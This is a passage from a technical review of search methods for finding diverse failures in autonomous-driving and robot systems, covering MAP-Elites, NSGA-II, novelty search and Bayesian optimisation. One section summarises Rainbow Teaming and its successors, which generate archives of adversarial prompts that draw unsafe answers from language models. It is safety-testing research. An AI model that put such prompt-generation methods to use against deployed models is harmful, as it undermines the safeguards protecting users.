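Validity rules like Dynasto's address the problem directly, but they depend on assumptions about what a good driver can do. If the assumed reaction time were one second instead of 0.2, the safe distance at 25 metres per second would be 30 metres instead of 10, and a crash after a cut-in at 15 metres would go from valid to invalid. The formula also accounts only for braking, so it excludes crashes that a skilled driver could have avoided by changing lanes and crashes in which the car could at least have reduced the speed of the impact. These exclusions matter because close cut-ins happen on real roads, and testers need to know if a car handles them badly.

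Dynasto's rules can also exclude a failure because of an unrelated earlier event, since, as written, they cover the whole run up to the collision. For example, the adversary might cut in too close without causing a crash, and twenty steps later the car might change lanes and hit the adversary's side. The rules would count that crash as invalid because of the earlier cut-in.

Fault attribution determines which vehicle caused a crash. AdvFuzz bases its rules on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model set of American traffic laws. The other vehicle is at fault if it hits the tested car from behind in the same lane, or if it was still changing lanes when they collided and the tested car had stayed in its own lane for the previous three seconds. AdvFuzz also makes the other vehicles drive less recklessly. They react to the tested car's position, and a vehicle approaching from behind speeds past the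 car before changing lanes. On the two-lane road, AdvFuzz attributed 470 of 540 violations (87%) to Apollo, the driving system being tested.

AdvFuzz's 87% is far above the other methods' 5% to 17%, but two of the researchers checked the other methods' violations by hand, while AdvFuzz's automatic rules classified its own. If those rules attribute too many violations to Apollo, the 87% is too high.

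Legal fault is also separate from whether the car could have avoided the crash. Applying the rules of Dynasto and AdvFuzz to the same three collisions gives opposite results for each one.

| Collision | Dynasto | AdvFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle completes a lane change eight metres ahead of the car, both at 25 metres per second, and the car hits it | Invalid, because the gap is under 10 metres | Tested car at fault |
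| The car completes a lane change just ahead of another vehicle, which hits it from behind without having accelerated | Valid | Other vehicle at fault |
| The car brakes hard for no reason, and a vehicle following at constant speed hits it from behind | Valid | Other vehicle at fault |

The last two cases are serious omissions from AdvFuzz's rules, and a team that used only those rules would discard both. A self-driving car that brakes for imaginary obstacles is dangerous even if the driver behind is legally at fault, and pulling in too close ahead of another vehicle is one of the main patterns that Dynasto found.

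Recorded traffic can keep scenarios close to how people actually drive without anyone having to write rules. Peng and colleagues train a diffusion model on nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. They then steer the model towards collisions while penalising vehicles that leave the road or hit bystanders. The model's training on ordinary driving limits how unrealistic the scenarios become, but the limit is soft, and 12.52% of adversaries still leave the road despite the penalties.

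Rare events can look implausible because nobody recorded them. The nuScenes scenes amount to about five and a half hours of driving, which is unlikely to include the events that adversarial testing is meant to find, such as a driver falling asleep or a vehicle going the wrong way on a slip road. Peng and colleagues deliberately keep some generated scenarios in which the adversary breaks traffic rules, such as driving against the traffic, because they consider them valuable for testing. Xie and colleagues are more doubtful about improbable dangers and suggest estimating how likely a scenario is in real traffic, which would let testers weight it instead of accepting or rejecting it.

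Every filter discards some real faults, so testers have good reason to keep the excluded failures and record which rule excluded each one. If one rule removes a large and varied group, testers could quickly tell whether it is too strict by watching a sample of the excluded videos.

### How many failure modes are still missing?

Once testers have sorted valid failures into modes, they can try to estimate how many modes they have not yet seen. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Böhme applied their methods to software testing, treating test inputs as animals and program behaviours as species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of the programming language and the aim of the tests, so failure modes can be treated as species too.

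The basic idea is that rare species carry almost all the information about unseen ones. If every mode in a sample has turned up 20 times, the sample is probably nearly complete, but if many have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. The Chao1 estimator turns this into a number:

Ŝ = S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of modes seen, n the number of failures, f₁ the number of modes seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. For large n, the factor (n − 1)/n is close to 1 and can be left out. With 12 modes seen, three of them once and two of them twice, the estimate is 12 + 9/4 = 14.25, or about two unseen modes.

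The formula can be derived by assuming that the number of times mode i appears in the sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. The expected number of unseen modes, f₀, is then the sum of e^(−λᵢ) over all modes. The expected f₁ is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and twice the expected f₂ is the sum of λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). For these expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

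Chao1 is therefore a lower bound. It is accurate when the rare modes are about equally rare, and too low when some are much rarer than others. The related Good–Turing estimator puts the probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode at f₁/n. If the 12 modes came from 200 failures, that is 3/200, or 1.5%.

Both formulas assume that the chance of drawing each mode stays roughly the same throughout. Adaptive search breaks this assumption by design. When a genetic algorithm finds a new mode, it breeds from that failure and soon produces ten failures in the mode instead of one. If that happens to the three modes seen once, f₁ drops to zero and the estimate falls from 14.25 to 12. The search then appears to have found every mode, although the extra failures give no evidence about whether others remain.

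Böhme tested the estimators on AFL, a program that looks for software bugs by altering earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. He ran it ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs and counted the distinct paths the inputs took through the code. For libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the average figures after six hours imply a total of about 8,900 paths, but AFL had found more than 10,800 after 800 hours. For an image library, the count levelled off and then jumped. In one run, it rose from about 2,000 paths to 2,500 after some 65 hours, long after a tester might have stopped.

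The error in the estimates fell below 10% within 12 hours for four of the six programs and within 48 hours for the other two. It was measured against figures at 100 hours, which Böhme warns may also be too low. These results give testers of self-driving cars little reassurance, because AFL can run tens of millions of inputs in 12 hours, whereas each method in the Dynasto experiments had 4,000 test runs.

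How testers prepare their data can also distort the estimate. Removing near-copies can reduce a mode with 30 nearly identical failures to a single failure, which raises f₁. Clustering tends to lower f₁. Dynasto's graph links each failure to several others however little they resemble it, and the Leiden algorithm assigns every failure to a cluster. A mode with one example is therefore likely to be merged into a larger group, even though the estimate depends on such modes.

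Testers can restore the assumption of fixed probabilities by treating each complete search as one sample. If they run the same search ten times from independent starting points, any adaptation happens within a run, and every run has the same chance of finding a given mode. They then count the modes found in exactly one run and in exactly two. With 12 modes found overall, three of them in one run and two in two runs, the corresponding formula gives an estimate of 12 + (9/10) × (9/4), or about 14.0 modes.

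This version still counts only modes that the same search could find. Böhme compares the restriction to a net that cannot catch animals smaller than its mesh. If the search cannot find some modes, the estimate will be too low however many runs the testers add.

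## How do evolutionary methods keep several failure modes in play?

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, all scenarios compete for places in the next population, so a kind of failure with slightly higher scores can crowd out the others. The mildest remedy is to lower the scores of scenarios that resemble each other. The most thorough is MAP-Elites, in which a scenario competes only with others of the same kind.

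### Dividing the score among neighbours

Fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Richardson proposed in 1987, divides each scenario's risk score by a count of its near neighbours:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ / mᵢ, where mᵢ = Σⱼ sh(Dᵢⱼ)

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between scenarios i and j, and the sum runs over the whole population, including i itself. In the simplest version, sh equals 1 − D/σ for distances below a chosen radius σ and 0 for larger distances. An exact copy adds 1 to the count, and a scenario at distance σ/2 adds 0.5.

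Suppose a population consists of two similar scenarios from region A and one from region B. The two in A are 0.05 apart, B is far from both, and the radius is 0.2. Each scenario in A then has a count of 1 + (1 − 0.05/0.2) = 1.75. (The numbers are invented.)

| Scenario | Risk score | Neighbour count | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.51 |
| Second in A | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
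| Only one in B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

B now has the highest score, and its chance in each draw of roulette selection rises from 25% to 37%.

Sharing also prevents the takeover that Goldberg and Deb calculated. If a region holds n identical scenarios with raw score r, each has a shared score of r/n, so the region's total chance of selection depends on r, not on n. When A scores 1.2 times as high as B, A's expected share is 55% in every generation. Without sharing, it rises to 97% in 20 generations. Sudholt's review includes a proof that sharing solves the bit-string problem, in which an ordinary algorithm almost never finds both of the best strings.

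These results depend on choosing a good radius, σ. If σ is so large that A and B count as neighbours, sharing no longer protects B, and if σ is too small, near-copies count as distinct. Testers must choose σ before they know how many failure regions exist or how far apart they are. They also need a suitable measure of distance. Even with a good radius and distance measure, sharing mainly preserves the kinds of failure already in the population and does little to help the search find others.

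### Several objectives at once

A single risk score can favour one failure mode from the start, so multi-objective search keeps several scores separate. NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm, compares scenarios by dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

The algorithm gives the first rank to all scenarios that no other scenario dominates. It sets them aside, gives the second rank to those that nothing in the remainder dominates, and continues until every scenario has a rank. It then fills the next population rank by rank. If only part of a rank fits, it prefers scenarios with a large crowding distance:

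Cᵢ = Σₘ (fₘ of the next scenario − fₘ of the previous one) / (highest fₘ − lowest fₘ)

For each objective m, the algorithm sorts the scenarios in the rank by fₘ and measures the gap between the two scenarios on either side of scenario i. It gives the first and last scenarios an infinite distance to keep the extremes.

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, used NSGA-II to test an industrial braking system that detects pedestrians. Nine variables describe each scenario's weather and road, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position and movement. The objectives are the pedestrian's distance from the car's field of view, the system's certainty that it has detected a pedestrian, and the speed of the impact. A scenario is critical if the pedestrian comes within 50 centimetres of the field of view, the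 certainty exceeds 50% and the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

Variety in these objectives need not mean variety in failure modes. Three invented failures, all with the pedestrian in view, illustrate the problem.

| Failure | Speed of impact | Certainty | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out on a curve | 60 km/h | 60% | 1 |
| Pedestrian steps out on a similar curve | 45 km/h | 90% | 1 |
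| Pedestrian crosses at the top of a ramp | 44 km/h | 85% | 2 |

The first two failures are both curve failures, and both get the first rank because neither dominates the other. The ramp failure is the only one of a different kind, but it gets the second rank because the second curve failure is slightly more severe on both measures. Crowding distance cannot correct this, because it also depends only on the objectives, which measure severity. The objectives would separate kinds of failure only if each measured a different kind, such as speeding or running a red light.

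Ben Abdessalem and colleagues improved the search with a decision tree, which splits scenarios by simple conditions such as whether the pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h. After five generations of NSGA-II, the algorithm builds a tree from all the scenarios simulated so far. It then restarts NSGA-II inside each branch where more than half the scenarios are critical, builds a new tree from the results, and repeats the process.

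Both versions ran 15 times for 24 hours each. Over all runs, plain NSGA-II found 411 distinct critical scenarios and the tree-guided version found 731, or 78% more. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in at least one variable, by a significant margin if the variable was continuous, so all 731 could belong to a few failure modes.

The method narrows the search. On average, critical branches covered 17.2% of the scenario space in the first tree and 3.5% in the last. In one early tree, 2% of the 636 scenarios on straight roads, ramps and the tightest curves were critical. These dozen or so failures could have been the first signs of other failure modes, but the algorithm does not search a branch where failures are so rare unless a later tree changes the branch's boundaries.

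Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also showed three of the final regions to engineers, who found them understandable and useful for debugging. In two of these regions, the car is driving faster than about 36 km/h on a curve, and the regions differ mainly in the pedestrian's speed and direction. The engineers attributed the failures to pedestrians entering the camera's view late on curved roads. If that is the cause in both regions, they represent one failure mode. The tree is good at describing where the system fails, but this is a different task from finding every way it fails.

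### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Novelty search ignores the risk score altogether and rewards a scenario for behaviour unlike anything the search has seen. The algorithm stores past behaviours in an archive, and a scenario's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

N(x) = [D(b(x), b₁) + … + D(b(x), b_k)] / k

where b(x) is a list of descriptors measured during the run, and b₁ to b_k are the neighbours' values.

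Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) showed why novelty search can work even when the tester has a goal. A simulated robot had to escape a maze in which the direct route led to a dead end. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in three of 40 runs, and novelty search succeeded in 39. The robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Similarly, a test generator may have to pass through harmless scenarios to get from one failure region to another.

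In a driving simulator, rewarding novelty alone would mostly produce harmless or absurd scenarios, so testers usually combine novelty with another aim. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. Their tool, EVITA, simulates two to eight vehicles, all running the driving system under test, and uses NSGA-II to search for scenarios in which they interact in many ways. The search therefore can't produce a crash simply by making a scripted driver ram the car.

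EVITA registers an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and the likely reason is another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. It assigns each change to one of eight directions, such as forward, left or backward-right, and counts the changes in each direction. The search favors scenarios with many interactions, few vehicles and high novelty, measured with k = 1 as the distance between the scenario's eight counts and those of the most similar earlier scenario.

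Because distance is calculated from counts, the objective rewards doubling a familiar interaction much more than adding a new one. Suppose an earlier scenario had 10 changes to the left and no others. A new scenario with 20 changes to the left is at a distance of 10, while one with 9 to the left and 1 to the right is at a distance of only 1.4.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which also tests several copies of a driving system at once but uses violations, such as collisions and speeding, as its objectives. They repeated each experiment ten times and sorted collisions into 968 possible types by point of impact, relative speed and angle. On five highway and suburban road networks, with the research planner FrenetiX, EVITA found significantly more types than DoppelTest. On a city street with Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest found 30 of four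 types, so EVITA's advantage there was larger in types than in total collisions.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this claim, but on Apollo, EVITA's collisions were more varied than DoppelTest's even though its interactions were slightly less varied. Something else must have helped, perhaps the smaller number of vehicles or EVITA's vehicles being able to start in motion. When Cavaleri and colleagues made all of EVITA's vehicles start from rest, as DoppelTest's do, the results were similar, which makes the second explanation less likely.

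### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of scenarios that differ from one another and are each as dangerous as possible for their kind. The best-known algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015. Testers first choose a few descriptors and divide the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid. The algorithm keeps at most one scenario in each cell, called the elite. After starting with some random scenarios, it repeats four steps:

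1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
2. Mutate the copy slightly.
3. Simulate the new scenario, which gives its risk score and its descriptors, and so its cell.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

In the experiment with the car and the cyclist, the descriptors could be the car's speed and the cyclist's position relative to the car when the two are closest. Dividing each descriptor into three intervals gives a grid of nine cells. The table shows five invented scenarios, scored by exp(−d) as before.

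| Scenario | Car's speed | Cyclist's position | Smallest distance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random | Medium | Right | 2 m | 0.14 | Stored, cell was empty |
| 2. Mutated from 1 | Medium | Right | 1 m | 0.37 | Replaces 1 |
| 3. Mutated from 2 | Slow | Ahead | 3 m | 0.05 | Stored, cell was empty |
| 4. Mutated from 3 | Slow | Ahead | 4 m | 0.02 | Discarded |
| 5. Mutated from 3 | Medium | Ahead | 0 m | 1.00 | Stored, cell was empty |

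The third scenario is important. Its score is so low that an ordinary genetic algorithm would probably drop it. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the only one of its kind so far, and it later leads to a collision. After the five scenarios, the archive contains these scores:

| | Cyclist ahead | Cyclist left | Cyclist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | – | – |
| Medium | 1.00 | – | 0.37 |
| Fast | – | – | – |

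In this literature, coverage usually means the share of cells that contain any scenario, which here is three out of nine, or 33%. Only one cell contains a collision, so the share of cells with a failure is 11%. Papers also report the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores of all elites, here 1.42. A high QD-score does not necessarily mean many failures, since nine near misses at one metre give 3.3, while three collisions and six empty cells give 3.

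Copies of one collision cannot take over an archive that keeps only the highest-scoring scenario in each cell. They all compete for the same cell, and every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next scenario, whatever its score. But if two failure modes fall into the same cell, the archive keeps only the one that scored higher.

Because of random variation in the simulator, a scenario may get an unusually high score once and then remain in its cell indefinitely. Running each scenario several times and averaging the scores reduces this risk but uses more of the simulation budget.

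### Two bottles in a row

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) applied MAP-Elites to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle on a table the person wants and helps reach it. A scenario consists of the bottles' positions and five deviations from a straight path in the simulated person's input. Its score is the time the robot takes to reach the right bottle, capped at ten seconds.

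In one version, the descriptors were the distance between two bottles and the total deviation in the person's input, with 2,500 cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly shifts and reshapes a Gaussian towards higher scores. Each method was run for five trials of 10,000 simulations. MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the cells and CMA-ES filled 38.9%, with random sampling in between. MAP-Elites had a QD-score of 11,216, compared with 7,422 for CMA-ES.

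By these figures, the average score per filled cell was about 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites and 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES. CMA-ES's scenarios were slightly worse for the robot on average, as expected of an optimiser that concentrates on high scores. MAP-Elites had the higher total because it filled 600 more cells.

In the most interesting failure, which nobody had anticipated, the robot stopped at the near bottle when the person wanted the one directly behind it, even though the person's input was almost perfect. No descriptor measured whether the bottles were in line, but the search found the case because it had to fill cells with accurate input as well as cells with noisy input. A search for the longest delay alone would not have required that.

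Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this failure to a rule that lowers the estimated cost of reaching a bottle once the robot is close to it. The rule made the robot overestimate the probability that the nearest bottle was the right one. Removing it also fixed a failure from a distant part of the archive, where noisy input had led the robot to the wrong bottle. Because the chosen descriptors can separate failures that a single repair fixes, an archive can have many more cells with failures than the system has faults.

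### Maps of roads and recorded traffic

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) chose descriptors more systematically. One of the systems they tested was a neural network that steers a simulated car. Four people looked at 40 random roads and named the features that seemed important, such as the number of turns. They then rated 400 more roads on these features, and the team picked the computable measures that agreed best with the ratings. The team followed the same procedure for a network that reads handwritten digits, but dropped smoothness as a feature because the assessors often disagreed about it and no measure matched their judgements.

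For the car, the team also measured driving behaviour by its average position in the lane and how much its steering varied. They ran MAP-Elites with five pairs of descriptors, ten times each for ten hours, and counted a failure when the car left its lane. DeepHyperion found 140 to 213 failures per run, depending on the pair. DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads on which the car behaves differently, found about five.

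The number of cells with a failure ranged from about 11 to 53 across the five pairs. The pair of behavioural measures had the highest count, although that version found fewer failures in total than another, so the difference must come at least partly from how each grid divides up the failures. The counts therefore can't be used to compare how many faults each version exposed. The comparison with DeepJanus has a similar limit, since a tool with five failures cannot fill more than five cells.

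DeepHyperion's maps also show how likely the car is to fail in each cell. The two maps with a clear danger zone both use the car's average position in the lane, while a map based only on the shape of the road has no such zone. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural descriptors may explain failures better. But a car that drives near the edge of its lane is close to failing by definition, so lane position is partly a measure of the failure itself. Engineers would learn more about which roads to avoid from a link between failures and sharp turns.

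Other archives start from recorded traffic. *CaDRE*, by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), changes one vehicle's steering and acceleration within fixed limits, and the tested car can react. The three scenes, a turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn, come from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. A collision with the tested car scores 1, a collision with any other vehicle scores 0, and any other outcome scores exp(−d).

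CaDRE's descriptors are the average change in steering and the time and direction of the impact, which form a grid of 4,000 cells. For scenarios without a collision, it uses the moment of closest approach instead. The algorithm is a variant of MAP-Elites that adapts the size and direction of its mutations during the search. When it stops making progress, it restarts from an elite, preferably one with many empty cells around it. In the lane-change scene, this preference raised the QD-score by up to 33% for the most difficult vehicle but lowered it for some others.

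CaDRE filled between 54% and 57% of the cells in each scene. For the turn across traffic, the paper reports a 158% gain in coverage over the best-performing baseline, but that figure compares CaDRE with a method that covered 21.9% of the grid. GOOSE, the baseline with the highest coverage in that scene, reached 27.9%. CaDRE covered about twice as much, a gain of 103%.

However, many of the filled cells contain near misses. Since a collision scores 1 and no scenario scores less than 0, the number of collisions in the archive cannot exceed the QD-score. The average QD-score for the lane change was 1,375, so at most 34% of the 4,000 cells contained a collision. The limit is 47% for the turn across traffic and 42% for the U-turn.

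Some of those collisions may also be due to the simplicity of the tested car. It brakes and swerves only when another vehicle comes within five metres in front of it, and does not react to vehicles approaching from behind or directly from the side. Huang and colleagues' simulator also ignores lanes and barriers, so vehicles can drive where there is no road. A grid with a descriptor for the direction of impact pushes the search toward collisions from every side, including those where this car does not react.

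Empty cells are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues suspect that many are impossible to fill. For instance, an early frontal collision cannot happen if no vehicle starts near the front of the car. So a coverage of 55% could mean that the search missed nearly half of the possible scenarios, or that it found almost all of them.

### An archive of prompts

The same method works for language models, where a test is a prompt and a failure is an unsafe answer. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) sorts prompts into a grid with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. The algorithm picks a target cell and has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit it, rather than changing a prompt at random and then checking where it belongs. Another model judges whether the new prompt leads to a less safe answer than the prompt already in that cell.

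The paper reports that over 90% of the prompts succeeded against every model tested. Because the archive holds one prompt per cell, a 90% success rate in a full grid means that about 90 of the 100 combinations contain a failure. This rate measures failure coverage more closely than the CaDRE figures do, although it depends on another language model's judgement.

Later work improved the quality of the archive more than its variety. *Ruby Teaming* (2024) added a memory of earlier changes to guide the rewriting. In its own experiments, the success rate rose by 20% to 74%, while an index of how evenly the prompts were spread rose by 6%. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each cell hold many prompts and found over 10,000 distinct prompts for one model, while the original design can store only 100. The extra prompts may reveal that a repair covers only part of a category, but they don't add categories to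 the grid.

### Diverse only along the chosen descriptors

All these archives force variety only in the features someone chose to measure. If a car fails in fog and in low sun for different reasons, a grid of impact speeds and angles may put both failures in one cell and discard one of them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found the aligned bottles without a suitable descriptor, but their method did not guarantee that they would.

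The other methods depend on similar choices. Fitness sharing needs a distance measure and a radius, novelty search needs a description of behaviour, and the objectives chosen for NSGA-II determine which differences it preserves. A grid has the advantage that testers can see the choice and debate it.

The number of simulations needed to fill the archive grows quickly as descriptors are added. With ten intervals each, k descriptors produce 10^k cells. Each method in the Dynasto experiments had 4,000 simulations, which allows 40 per cell with two descriptors, four with three, and fewer than one with four. With four descriptors, most cells would stay empty and few elites would be compared with another test, so the archive would list almost everything the search had tried.

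Wider intervals reduce the number of simulations needed. Samuelsen and Glette (2018) used MAP-Elites to find ways of walking for four simulated robots, with 20,000 evaluations per run, in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*. They compared grids of 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 cells over the same range of speeds and turning rates. One run beat another if it was at least as good in both coverage and average score and better in one of them. Runs with the coarsest grid beat runs with the finest grid 26 percentage points more often than they lost to them.

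But coverage is the share of cells that are filled, so it favours coarse grids. A 5 × 5 grid with 20 filled cells has 80% coverage, while a 9 × 9 grid with 50 filled cells has 62%, although it contains more than twice as many gaits. Wider cells also make it more likely that two failure modes fall in the same cell. The experiment supports using coarse grids when simulations are scarce, but it gives little evidence about how many failure modes they would miss.

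A tester can also limit the number of cells by dividing the descriptor space into a fixed number of irregular regions instead of a grid. The tester can then use ten descriptors and still have only 1,000 regions. But each region covers a large range of behaviour, so adding a descriptor still makes the archive less sensitive to differences in the others.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend choosing descriptors in rounds. Testers start with a few plausible ones, examine the failures, and add descriptors based on what they learn. After discovering the problem with the two bottles, for example, they could measure how closely the bottles line up and search again. This keeps each grid small, but it relies on the first round to produce failures that suggest useful descriptors.

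Testers can also have a neural network learn the descriptors from data. Cully's *Autonomous Skill Discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) did this for robots with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. Those numbers serve as the descriptors, and the network is retrained as the archive grows. Testers don't have to decide in advance which features matter, so the method could separate failures they hadn't thought to distinguish.

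An autoencoder preserves whatever helps it reconstruct the data, though, which may have little to do with why a car fails. If the data are trajectories in map coordinates, the easiest thing to learn is the car's location on the map. The archive could then fill up with the same crash on many different streets. Giving positions relative to the car would avoid that mistake, but then a person is again deciding what counts as different. Learned descriptors are also harder to interpret, because an engineer knows what to do with a cell labelled "sharp turn, high speed" but not with one defined by two numbers from a neural network.

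Whichever descriptors the search uses, testers can check the diversity of the failures by sorting them afterwards by a property the search did not use. For instance, they could run MAP-Elites on the shape of the road and then count the different driving errors in the archive. If failures from 50 cells all come from the same late steering response, the search has mostly found different roads that trigger one error.

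## How can Bayesian optimisation find more than one failure region?

Filling even a modest MAP-Elites grid can take thousands of simulations. Bayesian optimisation is meant for testers with a slow, detailed simulator, who may have time for only a few hundred. It fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model of the risk score, to all past results, including the harmless ones, and uses it to predict the scores of scenarios that nobody has simulated. But the standard method searches for the single most dangerous scenario, so testers who want several failure regions have to change the search objective.

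### Predicting the score of an untested scenario

Bayesian optimisation starts by simulating a few scenarios spread across the scenario space. It then repeats three steps until the simulation budget runs out:

1. Fit the surrogate model to all the results so far.
2. Rate the untested scenarios with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful it would be to simulate each one.
3. Simulate the scenario with the highest rating and add its score to the results.

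The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every untested scenario x, it predicts a bell curve of possible scores with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). These predictions depend on a kernel, a formula for how closely the scores of two scenarios should be related. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, use a common kernel that in its simplest form is

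k(x, x′) = s² exp(−D² / 2ℓ²)

where D is the distance between the scenarios and s² is the variance of the score before any simulation. The length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a result reaches. After n simulations with scores r = (r₁, …, r_n), and with a mean of zero assumed beforehand, the predictions are

μ(x) = kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ r

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k

Here k is the list of kernel values between x and each simulated scenario, K is the n × n table of kernel values among the simulated scenarios, I is the identity matrix, and σ_n² is the variance of any random noise in the scores. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of past scores. For a given kernel, the predicted deviation depends only on which scenarios were simulated, not on their scores.

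With one noise-free simulation and s = 1, the formulas reduce to μ = c r₁ and σ² = 1 − c², where c is the kernel value between the two scenarios. Suppose the simulated scenario scored r₁ = 0.9 and the length scale is 0.2, with all parameters rescaled to between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.1, the predicted mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.47. At a distance of 0.6, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is still almost 1, so the simulation provides practically no information about scenarios that far away.

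### One choice, three rules

Three acquisition functions are especially common. Probability of improvement is the chance that a scenario beats the best score so far, r⁺. Expected improvement also counts by how much it would beat it. The upper confidence bound ignores the best score and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

PI(x) = Φ(z)

EI(x) = E[max(r(x) − r⁺, 0)] = (μ(x) − r⁺) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z)

UCB(x) = μ(x) + λσ(x)

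where z = (μ(x) − r⁺) / σ(x), Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution, and λ is a weight that the tester chooses. Some versions of the probability of improvement require the new score to beat r⁺ by a set margin.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.94 and the search has to choose between two scenarios. Scenario a lies close to a known failure, and scenario b lies in unexplored space. (The numbers are invented.)

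| | Scenario a | Scenario b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.95 | 0.50 | |
| Predicted deviation | 0.02 | 0.30 | |
| Probability of improvement | 0.69 | 0.07 | a |
| Expected improvement | 0.0140 | 0.0095 | a |
| Upper confidence bound, λ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | a |
| Upper confidence bound, λ = 2 | 0.99 | 1.10 | b |

Probability of improvement scores a far higher than b, although a will probably beat the record by a few hundredths at most. Expected improvement separates the two much less, because b could beat the record by a wide margin. The upper confidence bound switches from a to b when λ exceeds about 1.6.

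Setting λ to 2 would not solve the problem, because all three rules explore in order to find the highest score. Suppose failures in region A score up to 0.95 and failures in region B up to 0.90. After a few simulations in B, expected improvement there is close to zero, and the search moves elsewhere, even if B is due to a separate fault and the search has sampled only one corner of it. In the cyclist experiment, the score exp(−d) cannot exceed 1, so no scenario can improve on a direct hit. To cover several regions, the search needs an aim other than finding one maximum, or at least a mechanism that keeps it sampling elsewhere.

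### Random guesses at the risk function

Thompson sampling still searches for a maximum but chooses each scenario partly at random. It draws a function from the Gaussian process. This function gives every scenario a guessed score, consistent with the results so far. Thompson sampling then simulates the scenario with the highest guessed score.

If a and b were the only candidates and their scores were independent, b would score higher than a in about 7% of the draws. With 20 separate unexplored areas like b, at least one would score higher than a in about three quarters of the draws. The search therefore explores more when more of the space is unexplored, without anyone having to choose λ.

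Awasthi and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with probability of improvement on a motion planner for a two-lane highway. The planner controls a car that comes up behind a slower vehicle and must follow it, overtake it or stop. It repeatedly solves an optimisation problem in which avoiding a collision is a hard constraint, so the simulations produced no collisions. But the planner can still fail, either by swerving off the road while overtaking or by not finding any valid plan at the start.

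In the simpler version of the experiment, the scenario has three parameters: the car's speed (5 to 25 metres per second), the other vehicle's speed (0 to 20) and the initial gap (50 to 100 metres). Awasthi and colleagues first simulated a full grid of 1,331 scenarios and grouped the results with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm found two clusters of failures: 56 scenarios in which the car left the road and 52 in which the planner found no plan.

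They then ran each combination of acquisition function and risk score ten times, starting from 15 scenarios spread over the space and allowing up to 150 simulations. One risk score was the car's largest sideways distance from the centre of the road, and the other was the planner's error status. Thompson sampling found both clusters in every run. Probability of improvement missed at least one cluster in five of ten runs with the distance score and in two of ten with the error status. In one of these failed runs, the search found a failure and kept testing close to it.

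The paper instead emphasises that the search needed fewer than 100 simulations on average to find the first failure in each cluster, compared with 1,331 for the grid. It gives no averages for probability of improvement, because of the failed runs. But a tester who wants one failure from each cluster doesn't need to simulate the whole grid. Simulating the grid's scenarios in random order would hit both clusters after about 36 simulations on average, and the chance of missing one after 150 is less than 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Thompson sampling is less repetitive than probability of improvement, but it doesn't show that either is better than random testing.

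The choice of score helps explain the failed runs. When the planner finds no plan, the car never moves, and the simulation records its starting position, 1.75 metres from the centre of the road, which is half the 3.5 metres that count as leaving it. These failures therefore get a distance score that looks harmless, and a surrogate fitted to that score will steer the search away from them.

This effect was stronger in a version with six parameters, which added the car's sideways position, wind and road friction. In this grid, the car left the road in 31% of scenarios and the planner found no plan in 3.6%. With the distance score, Thompson sampling quickly found cases where the car left the road but was unreliable at finding cases where the planner found no plan. One run needed 472 simulations to find one, while random draws from the grid would need about 28 on average. Alternating between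 the two scores made the search much faster and more consistent. As with multi-objective evolutionary search, the second score helped because it measured a different kind of failure.

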